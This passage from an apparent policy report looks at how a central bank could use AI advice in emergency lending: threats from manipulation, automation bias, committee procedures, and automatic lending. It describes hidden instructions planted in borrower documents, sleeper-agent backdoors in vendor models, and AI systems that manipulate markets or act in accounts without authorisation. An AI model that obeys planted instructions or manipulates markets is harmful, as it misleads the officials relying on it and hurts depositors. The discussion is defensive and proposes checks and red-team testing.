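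Loan applicants, like job applicants, have a stake in the outcome and write the document that the model assesses, so they can try to manipulate the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about research grants. It proposes converting every submission to a standard form before the model reads it, and scoring signs of attempted manipulation as part of the evaluation.

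Executives of a failing bank may have little left to lose, so they might hide instructions in papers for a central bank despite the serious legal risk. The file may also include property valuations and financial statements from the bank's customers, who could have hidden instructions in them years earlier to get a loan. Those instructions would have been meant for the bank's own AI model, but the central bank's model would process them too.

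The 14 percent success rate against the trading agent may understate this risk. That agent had one narrow goal, and instructions to abandon it mostly failed. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports success rates of 98.6 percent for hidden instructions across several language models. Summarising a long file is more like reviewing a manuscript than trading shares, though these studies did not test bank documents.

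*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, explains that keyword searches and conventional firewalls tend to miss planted instructions because they have the same form as ordinary language. Staff can find hidden words by comparing the text the model received with the printed page, but this will not reveal a false statement in plain view, such as an inflated property valuation.

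### Data and models from vendors

A central bank can check a borrower's documents more easily than it can check a model it has bought. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they receive a special instruction and then give deceptive answers. Such a model could pass every test on past crises, because the test cases would not contain the instruction. An attacker could also corrupt a vendor's training data.

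One compromised vendor could affect many institutions. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that private firms and public authorities rely heavily on a small group of outside providers.

Attackers can also take over an institution's own tools. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the company's investigation described a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the use of an internal AI tool. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, also reports that the hackers had compromised the AI tool.

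### Private systems that predict the central bank's response

People who can predict what the central bank's system will recommend can try to trigger that recommendation. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of bonds and expects the system to recommend emergency lending against them once their price falls by 5 percent. The fund sells $500 million of the bonds into a thin market and loses $15 million on the sale. If the lending then lifts the price to 2 percent above its starting level, the fund gains $190 million on the bonds it kept. This would be easier if the lending were automatic, but officials who nearly always follow the system's advice are almost as predictable.

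Danielsson and Uthemann ask how to stop private AI from deliberately creating fire sales or runs to set off a bailout. They also argue that an AI system told only to maximise profit might manipulate a market without anyone instructing it to. They cite the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund LTCM as a case from before AI in which market participants deliberately created or amplified stress for profit.

Private AI systems would have difficulty learning the central bank's behaviour from experience because emergency loans are rare. But they might not need many examples if both sides use the same commercial model. A bank could give its own copy a draft loan application and adjust the figures until the recommendation improves. The bank's copy would lack the central bank's instructions and confidential data, but it might overvalue the same loans as the central bank's copy does.

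Being predictable also has benefits. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect private AI systems to factor the central bank's likely response into decisions about whether to run. Those systems may run early if they predict that the central bank will be unprepared. This is another reason to announce the general policy in advance, though the inputs to the central bank's AI system and their weights should stay as confidential as the lending threshold. The central bank could also test its system before a crisis by having a separate team try to obtain an undeserved loan.

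The two economists propose direct links through which a central bank's AI could query private firms' systems about how they would react to a policy. Officials could use the answers to spot some of this behaviour in advance. But each query would also give the firms a hint about what the central bank is considering, and a firm might train its system to answer strategically.

### The attacker's choice of target and timing

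Danielsson and Uthemann describe a "defender's dilemma" in which an attacker needs only one weakness, while the defender has to watch the whole system. If a central bank uses 20 inputs and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each one, the chance of corrupting at least one is 64 percent. AI may increase the attacker's advantage. In November 2026 the ECB warned that AI could make attacks cheaper and faster and defence more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

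The central bank can reduce an attacker's advantage by not letting any single input decide the outcome. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting each input, and the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting two particular inputs is 0.25 percent. This calculation does not hold if both inputs depend on the same source, as when a forged letter causes withdrawals and the central bank treats the letter and the withdrawals as separate evidence.

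Attackers can also choose when to strike. Danielsson argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock, and calls an attack that occurs when the system is already under stress a "double coincidence". A payment failure that would be a costly technical problem on a calm day could have worsened the crisis on 16 March 2020, during the rush for cash at the start of the pandemic.

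Stress makes manipulation harder to recognise. Officials and bank executives are already in emergency meetings, and markets may take a missing payment as a sign of insolvency, whatever caused it. An AI system trained on bank failures could make the same mistake. The Bank of New York's computer fault in 1985 shows why staff should check whether a payment failed for technical reasons before they use the missed payment in a solvency estimate.

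An attacker can watch funding costs, market volatility and the use of central bank facilities, and strike when they show that the financial system is weak. A hostile state can wait for such a moment, or it could create stress by spreading a false report about one bank before attacking another target. Danielsson warns that authorities may become overconfident after handling many attacks on calm days. A central bank should therefore practise its input checks under the conditions of a run, with staff short of time and several inputs wrong at once.

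### Four checks, from fastest to slowest

Staff can make four checks in an afternoon. The times below are rough estimates for a central bank that has already arranged access to the data, a second system and a list of telephone numbers.

| Check | Minutes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with data the borrower does not control | 5 | Facts that no outsider records, such as the real quality of many loans |
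| Rerun the estimate without the suspect source | 10 | False information that has already affected other inputs |
| Ask a separately built system | 20 | Errors that both systems share |
| Telephone a counterparty | 45 | Mistakes or lies by the counterparty |

A central bank can check a bank's figures against outside data. If it runs a payment system, it can see money leaving the bank directly. It can also check securities against the custodian's records and compare month-end cash with daily balances. These checks quickly expose the regional bank's one-night borrowing, but they do little about a forged letter, because the withdrawals in the payment records are real.

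Staff can rerun the system without the suspect source to see whether the decision changes. Removing the letter lowers the estimate from 0.69 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The decision depends on the letter, so it is worth taking the time to verify it. If the decision had stayed the same, officials could have checked the letter later. The new estimate is still too high because the system continues to count the withdrawals that the letter caused. Staff should also remove any inputs that changed soon after the letter appeared.

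Officials who run this check may dismiss damaging reports that are true. Wang and Saxena point out that a fake and a genuine news report can look exactly alike, so a filter that judges only the text will also block real warnings. Officials should use the rerun to decide what to verify, not as a reason to discard bad news.

**A separately built system can provide a check.** It should come from another vendor and use different data, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend. Using an open-weight model may not be enough, since Danielsson notes that these models learn from much the same data as the leading commercial ones.

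The effect of manipulation also depends on how the central bank combines the systems' answers. Wang and Saxena compared several arrangements of AI agents. When three analysts sent separate assessments to a fourth agent, which combined them for the trader, fabricated information changed 9 percent of decisions. When the analysts debated one another, it changed 74 percent, almost the same as for a single agent. The debate created an apparent consensus around the false story. A central bank should therefore get each system's answer before showing it the others' answers. All the analysts read the same news, so the experiment did not measure how much giving them separate data would help.

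Staff can call the larger bank to check whether it really cancelled the credit line. They should use a phone number already on file, because a forged letter may give a false one and AI can imitate voices. They should also choose carefully whom to call, because although the larger bank already knows about its own credit line, a bank that has not seen the rumour may take the question as a warning and stop lending.

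A second news outlet can't replace the call if it has only copied the first. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, requiring confirmation from another source removed the effect of a fake headline. When the confirmation check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. All four real hoaxes they tested would probably have passed a check of the publisher's name, including a fake press release that went out through a wire service in 2000 and cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

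The four checks take 80 minutes if staff do them one after another. If staff start the telephone call first and run the other checks while they wait, they need about 45 minutes, which saves almost $600 million at the regional bank's assumed cost of delay. Once the larger bank has confirmed that the letter is forged, officials can return the estimate to 0.2 and lend.

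## Weighing AI advice under time pressure

The AI system's advice can be wrong even if staff find nothing wrong with the inputs. Suppose the committee deciding on the regional bank's loan has two hours to settle on the probability that the bank is insolvent. The head of supervision has estimated 20 percent, and the AI system estimates 69 percent. The committee could give the system's estimate too much weight or too little. Researchers have studied both mistakes, mostly in experiments with doctors and online volunteers.

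### What automation bias is

Automation bias covers two errors. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the system wrongly rates the regional bank insolvent and the committee refuses the loan. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the system lists three other banks at risk of a run, the committee may not look at a fourth that is also at risk.

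The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the psychologists Mosier and Skitka with the term, and cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) for the observation that blind trust often replaces the search for information. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to use all the evidence they have.

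Following advice that turns out to be wrong is not always automation bias. If a system is right nine times out of ten, officials alone are right seven times out of ten, and nobody can tell the good advice from the bad, then officials do best to follow it every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore sets a higher standard, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names the four possible outcomes:

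| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

Detrimental adherence also includes cases in which the person would have made the same mistake alone. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of these, but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the model. They changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one in only the remaining 12.

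Anchoring is a related tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or the borrower. Researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)*

If the head of supervision moves from 20 percent to 44.5 percent after seeing the system's 69 percent, she has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. With a lending threshold of 50 percent, a weight above 0.61 would change her decision from lending to refusing. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice, although moving halfway is generally reasonable if the adviser is independent. A large weight is therefore a mistake only if the advice is not good enough to justify it.

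Decision-makers can also err by rejecting good advice. According to Medical Economics, about 75 percent of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, in which people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Early mistakes can also make people distrust an algorithm, so a committee that saw the system wrongly flag a bank might dismiss a later warning that is correct.

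### Professionals who received wrong advice

The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

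The experiment resembles the gradual build-up of trust behind AI wrong-way risk, but it exaggerates the danger in one respect. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would probably lose its users' trust eventually.

Training does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course were given 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from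 the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often 46 physicians, mostly skin specialists, were misled by wrong AI advice and how often they failed to use correct advice. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When physicians were right and the system was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 percent). When they were wrong and the system was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases (36 percent).

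The physicians made the two errors at almost the same rate, but rejecting good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as following bad advice, because the system was usually right. A central bank that tried only to stop its officials from following bad advice could lose more than it gained. The balance would change if the system were wrong more often in a crisis, as AI wrong-way risk implies.

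The physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Officials may likewise abandon a correct solvency estimate for a wrong one if the wrong one comes with references to real examination reports.

Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers could not tell from physicians' notes who had received a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors in the assessments, so the trial does not show what physicians would have done with a wrong one.

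### What time pressure changes

Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure directly. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images they had a 10-second countdown.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias when a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold but their estimate with wrong advice was on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7 percent. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280. In these cases, however, the average error was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely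 give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

The countdown also raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. In the lending example, that would move the head of supervision's final figure from about 44 to 46 percent, still below the threshold. An increase of this size would change only close decisions. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that time pressure weakened participants' tendency to favour advice close to their own estimate. They relied on the system more, whether or not its advice was close to that estimate.

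*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect with 316 online participants. The participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Among participants who saw the recommendation immediately, a timer raised how often they followed wrong or second-best advice from 41 to 59 percent.

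But the advice was also more valuable under time pressure. With the timer, accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent among people without AI, but only from 77 to 74 percent among those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately. The benefit of having AI grew from 11 to 23 percentage points, so part of the extra reliance was a sensible response to having less time to think.

Face matching shows a similar pattern. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. A simulated system, which was right 92.3 percent of the time, then gave its answer. This help improved people's accuracy most when they had the least time, but they still did worse on average than the system alone. The system made only two errors at each duration, so the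 experiment provides better evidence on how people use good advice than on how they use bad advice.

Advice can also make people less accurate. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people inspecting luggage were right 86.3 percent of the time with an automated aid and 88.3 percent without it. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, mostly because people missed more target objects. This study comes closer to measuring omission errors than most of the medical trials, which showed advice on every case and so could not measure what doctors overlooked when a system gave none. At a central bank, the equivalent error could be missing trouble at a bank that no one is watching.

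Researchers disagree about how consistently time pressure increases reliance on outside tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect robust, but Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on automation when time was short. A committee should expect to rely more on AI under time pressure, but it cannot assume that it will, or that greater reliance will always do harm.

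### When people with AI do worse than the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative, so the result may have been out of date by 2026.

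In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis on an almost entirely different set of experiments, using generative AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 70th percentile. But they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI. Part of this gap may arise because choosing the better of two noisy scores favours whichever was lucky.

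Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular committee. A central bank needs to know how well its own officials do alone, how well the system does alone and how well they do together. It can measure all three in rehearsals. Without the first two figures, it might credit the system with an improvement and miss that its officials had partly undone it by overriding good advice.

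Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. This is consistent with having an AI system value the collateral while officials judge what the bank's owners and depositors will do. But the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways, which could explain the better results.

### How far the results apply to a crisis committee

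No published experiment appears to have given central bankers, bank supervisors or risk managers AI advice that was sometimes wrong. One of the closest studies in finance, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), was a field experiment with a large German savings bank, but it examined how customers responded to advice from a human working with AI. The evidence from medicine and online puzzles therefore has to serve as a rough guide.

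Committee members' expertise should help them somewhat in resisting wrong AI advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on AI fell with years of experience. Experts may also benefit less from good advice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review of 45 studies, reports this pattern but notes that the results were inconsistent.

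However, a central banker with long experience may have little experience of bank runs. A governor with 30 years in office may have decided on only two emergency loans, without the feedback a radiologist gets from reading thousands of mammograms and learning from later tests which readings were wrong. In deciding on emergency loans, the governor may be closer to the inexperienced radiologist.

A solvency estimate is also harder to check than a logic puzzle, where everything a person needs is on the screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Officials also know less about an AI system than about their own staff. They may know that one economist is always gloomy and that another goes quiet when unsure. VoxEU's *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* argues that senior officials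 need to understand how AI advice differs from a human specialist's.

The participants in these experiments decided alone, but a committee deliberates. If each of five members has a 35 percent chance of following wrong advice, the rate among Chanda's physicians, and they judge independently, the chance that a majority follows it is about 24 percent. If they all see the same figure and influence one another, it could be as high as 35 percent. Deliberation could reduce the risk further if one member knows something that exposes the error, or increase it if the chair endorses the system's figure before anyone else speaks.

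Most participants also made many decisions in a row, from 6 medical cases to 78 pairs of faces, which gave them a chance to notice when the system looked unreliable. A crisis committee decides once, so a habit that improves the average over many cases may still fail in that one decision. A 10-second countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of an afternoon with a 6 p.m. deadline, frightened colleagues and ringing telephones.

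### Choosing a procedure

A central bank can choose in advance how AI advice will reach the committee. The times below are rough estimates for a committee that has practised the procedure.

| Procedure | Evidence | Extra time | How it can waste good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record members' own estimates first | People follow wrong advice less often, but with no clear gain in accuracy | 5 minutes | Members defend their first figure |
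| Show a range | Indirect, from studies of wording | 1 minute | Members ignore a wide range |
| Show the strongest case against the advice | Indirect, from one medical trial | 10 minutes | A persuasive objection defeats correct advice |
| Appoint a challenger | None in these experiments | 15 minutes | The same, or members tune the challenger out |
| Show advice only where the system tested well | Better predictions in two other fields | None that day, weeks beforehand | The system is silent when it could have helped |

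**Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice** has the most direct evidence. In the alien experiment under time pressure, people who answered first followed wrong or second-best advice 44 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people who saw the advice immediately. They took longer, at 55 seconds per puzzle compared with 41, and their accuracy was 76 percent compared with 74, a difference that could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to advice, including good advice.

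To quantify this objection, suppose the system is wrong about one bank in five and either mistake costs $10 billion. If recording their own estimates led members to follow wrong advice 15 percentage points less often, it would save an average of 0.2 × 0.15 × $10 billion, or $300 million. Five minutes of delay would cost about $83 million at the regional bank's rate of $1 billion an hour, leaving $217 million. But rejecting correct advice one percentage point more often would cost 0.8 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $80 million. An increase of 3 points would cost $240 million, so the procedure would do more harm than good.

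The five minutes need not delay the decision if members write down their estimates while staff are still checking the inputs. The procedure also records how far each member's estimate moved, which the central bank can study afterwards.

Two experiments count against recording your own judgment before seeing the AI's. In one, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Physicians who saw its diagnosis before giving their own scored 85 percent, those who saw it afterwards scored 82 percent, and those working without AI scored 75 percent. The difference between the first two groups is not clear, but the group that saw the AI's view first did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

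Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay giving a reasoned decision. With only 10 minutes, those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays, and people who had used the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents.

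These results may differ because the AI systems did different tasks. Zhi's participants had too much to read, and the chatbot could help them get through it. Swaroop's participants could see all the information they needed, and the system suggested an answer. A committee with 300 pages of contracts and two hours could therefore use AI summaries from the start, but wait to see the AI's solvency estimate until members have recorded their own. No experiment has tested this combination.

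Staff should also keep the members' estimates away from the system. In Everett's trial, the AI was supposed to produce an independent list of diagnoses, but when the physician had entered three initial diagnoses first, the AI's list included all three in 48 percent of sampled cases. When the AI had gone first, that happened in only 3 percent. If the head of supervision types in "we think 20 percent" and the system answers 25 percent, the agreement may be very little evidence that either estimate is right.

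Showing members a range would help most when it crosses the lending threshold. The system's estimate of 69 percent uses its false alarm rate from calm periods, and using its crisis rate instead gives 36 percent. The 69 percent figure alone supports refusing the loan, but the range shows members that the decision depends on which rate applies.

There is little evidence that ranges help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people followed wrong answers less often when the AI expressed uncertainty in words such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. Numerical ranges may work differently, and members who want a single figure may just take the midpoint. A range that is too narrow would do more harm than no range, because it would make a guess look precise.

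**The strongest case against the advice** could be a single page of reasons why the estimate might be wrong, written by the system or by staff. Everett's version of GPT-4 compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians who used it did better than those without AI, whereas an earlier trial with ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases found no significant improvement. This is encouraging, but the special version also differed in other ways, so the criticism may not have caused the gain. A language model can also write a convincing case against a correct estimate, and a tired committee may be unable to tell the difference. (Adding the system's own explanation is a separate remedy with mixed results.)

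**A challenger** is a committee member whose job is to question the advice. None of these experiments tested this role. It would suit someone who has rejected wrong advice in rehearsals, because Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* also reports that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems spotted faulty AI answers more often. The challenger should question the committee's view as well as the system's. Otherwise the role adds to the tendency to reject good advice, and Chanda's physicians lost more correct answers that way than by following bad advice.

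**Limiting advice to cases where the system tested well** prevents some bad advice from reaching the committee. Swaroop and colleagues cite two studies, on predicting reoffending and on predicting income, in which people did better when they saw recommendations only where the AI was more likely to be right than they were. However, people without time pressure relied on advice more when it appeared less often, perhaps because they took its appearance as a sign of quality. This effect disappeared under time pressure.

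Past runs are scarce in emergency lending, so this rule could stop the system from giving advice on most hard cases. Members might also take the absence of advice as reassurance, which would be an omission error. The screen should therefore state that the system has not been tested on this kind of bank, rather than leave the field blank.

On this evidence, a central bank should have members record their own estimates while staff check the inputs, then show the system's range beside those estimates, with a note of where the system has and has not tested well. This adds only a minute or two. The challenger and the written case against the advice take longer and have weaker support, so it makes sense to keep them for decisions in which the members' estimates and the system's fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The regional bank is such a case. Arguing about it for 25 minutes would cost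 a little over $400 million, which is worth paying only if the argument lowers the chance of a $10 billion mistake by more than about 4 percentage points.

### Signs that a committee has stopped judging

Members rarely notice that they are deferring to a machine, because advice tends to make people more confident. The pathology staff in Rosbach's study rated their confidence higher with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it also relied on it more. The Next Web reports a more extreme case in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. With AI advice, the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 percent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent.

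The chair, or an official with no vote, can watch for the following signs during the meeting:

- Nobody has said "I don't know" since the system's estimate appeared.
- Members who began with different figures now all give the system's figure, though no new facts have arrived.
- Members cite the documents behind the estimate, but nobody has opened them.
- The discussion covers only the banks and risks that the system flagged.
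- Each decision takes less time than the last, even when the cases are harder.
- Members dismiss everything the system produces because it made one mistake earlier in the day.

None of these proves that the committee is wrong. Members may agree with the system because the bank is insolvent, and experienced people get faster. The chair can check whether members have made their own judgment by turning off the screen and asking each of them for a figure, the main reason for it and one fact that would change it. If the only reason anyone can give is that the system recommended it, the committee has yet to make its own judgment. A short break may not fix this, because in the first of Swaroop's experiments people who had worked against a timer kept behaving in much the same way after the timer was gone.

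## Choosing between human approval and automatic lending

The procedures for the regional bank depend on officials having an afternoon to decide. Danielsson and Uthemann think that officials may have only minutes in a crisis driven by AI, and that central banks should let some emergency loans start without anyone's approval. The usual alternative is a human in the loop, where nothing happens until a person approves it. A middle option is a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can stop it.

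### The argument for automatic lending

Danielsson and Uthemann set out the argument in their 2025 policy brief. It has four steps:

1. AI at private firms makes runs faster. After a shock, each firm decides whether to stay or to run, which means selling risky assets and withdrawing its money. The first to leave gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. AI systems reach this decision and act on it quickly, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.
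2. Firms run sooner if they expect a slow central bank. Their AI systems take the likely official response into account, and if the central bank looks unprepared, leaving early may be the best choice.
3. Waiting for human approval can therefore make a crisis more likely.
4. Some lending should therefore start automatically once an indicator crosses a preset level. The central bank would fix the collateral requirements and haircuts beforehand.

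Danielsson and Uthemann write that human approval "may even be counterproductive" and that automatic lending may be the only viable option. They would consider opening it to nonbank firms that are large enough in important markets. They also think central banks will probably need both fixed triggers and an AI system that chooses the intervention.

The first three steps do not fully support the fourth. Even if runs become faster and slow approval makes them worse, a central bank might be able to speed up approval enough by preparing in advance.

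### The model of staying and running

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), accepted by the *Journal of Financial Stability*, supports part of this argument with a mathematical model. Many investors, some human and some AI, each choose to stay or run. A crisis happens if the share who get their money out reaches θ, a measure of the financial system's resilience. An investor who runs gets nothing. One who stays pays a cost *c* and receives *b* if there is no crisis.

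Each investor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ and runs if that estimate is low enough. As in Rochet and Vives's model, investors on the borderline consider every level of withdrawals by the others equally likely. Investors stay if they think the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least *c*/*b*, the cost of staying divided by what it pays if there is no crisis. If staying costs $5 and pays $10, *c*/*b* is 0.5, and the system fails whenever it could not survive losing half its investors.

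AI changes the model in three ways. First, it gives investors more accurate private estimates. The threshold stays the same, but the outcome becomes closer to all or nothing, because fewer investors withdraw needlessly just above the threshold and more withdraw just below it.

Second, AI systems that learn from similar data tend to react to the same public information. If that information is accurate enough compared with private estimates, running and staying can each be self-fulfilling, so a financial system might survive one day and fail the next even if its resilience hasn't changed.

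The third change is speed. Humans who try to run get out with probability *p*, while AI investors always do. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the system fails when its resilience is below

*θ\** = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. With *c*/*b* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 if all investors are human, 0.40 if half are AI and 0.50 if all are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive if all investors were human but fail if half were AI.

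The model does not include time, so it is not evidence that crises will take minutes. It represents speed only as a better chance of withdrawing money before it is too late. If people with banking apps already succeed 95 percent of the time, replacing half of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to about 0.488. Silicon Valley Bank's customers succeeded much less often than 95 percent of the time, because the regulator closed the bank before most of the expected withdrawals could take place.

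The model also has no central bank, so Danielsson and Uthemann argue for the second step in words. It is easy to extend the formula to include one. Suppose half of the investors are AI, and a loan would raise the system's resilience by 0.15 if it came in time. The threshold then falls by 0.15 times the probability that investors give to that:

| Chance that the loan comes in time | Resilience below which investors run |
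|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.265 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

A system with a resilience of 0.30 would fail if investors gave the loan a 20 percent chance and survive if they gave it 90 percent. This supports the second step. However, the calculation depends only on whether investors expect the money in time, so it works equally well if a person approves the loan. If a well-prepared committee could make the loan 90 percent likely to arrive in time, automatic lending would add little. (The calculation also assumes that a loan always helps, which is not true if the borrower is insolvent.)

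### Evidence that AI speeds up runs

Michael Barr, by then a Fed governor, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November 2026 (Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that AI agents might detect a better interest rate or a sign of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically. Banks and regulators would have less time to respond. According to a Hong Kong newspaper report of the speech, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), agents could shorten a bank run to minutes.

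Barr was warning about the future, as he said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had made a similar point in June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Consumers mostly used agents for recommendations and still made the payments themselves.

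Agents also need permission to move money. Barr reported that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation that the banks could verify. Requiring customers to confirm large transfers themselves would slow a run, however quickly their agents tried to withdraw money.

Researchers have used simulations to study how AI depositors and investors might behave. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors over 12 rounds. In each round, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide whether the depositor withdrew. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash first, then sold assets at a discount. It could survive if depositors kept their money in the bank.

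In these runs of the simulation, Fu and colleagues tested seven language models five times each, and the bank failed 77 percent of the time. It failed in every run with four of the models, but survived all five runs with one DeepSeek model. AI depositors can therefore stabilise a bank or destroy it, depending partly on the model.

Allowing depositors to form a coalition, whose members could leave only after giving notice, cut the failure rate to 26 percent. Paying depositors to promise to stay helped less, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Across the study's experiments, 82 percent of simulations ended well when participants had committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less. This supports making promises early, before withdrawals lead to more withdrawals. But depositors made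 the promises, and the simulation had no central bank.

*Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares two kinds of AI. In its simulation, 30 of a fund's 50 investors can either redeem their shares (take their money out) or stay. To pay investors who redeem, the fund sells assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay. The strength of the economy is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best below 0.5 and staying is best above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

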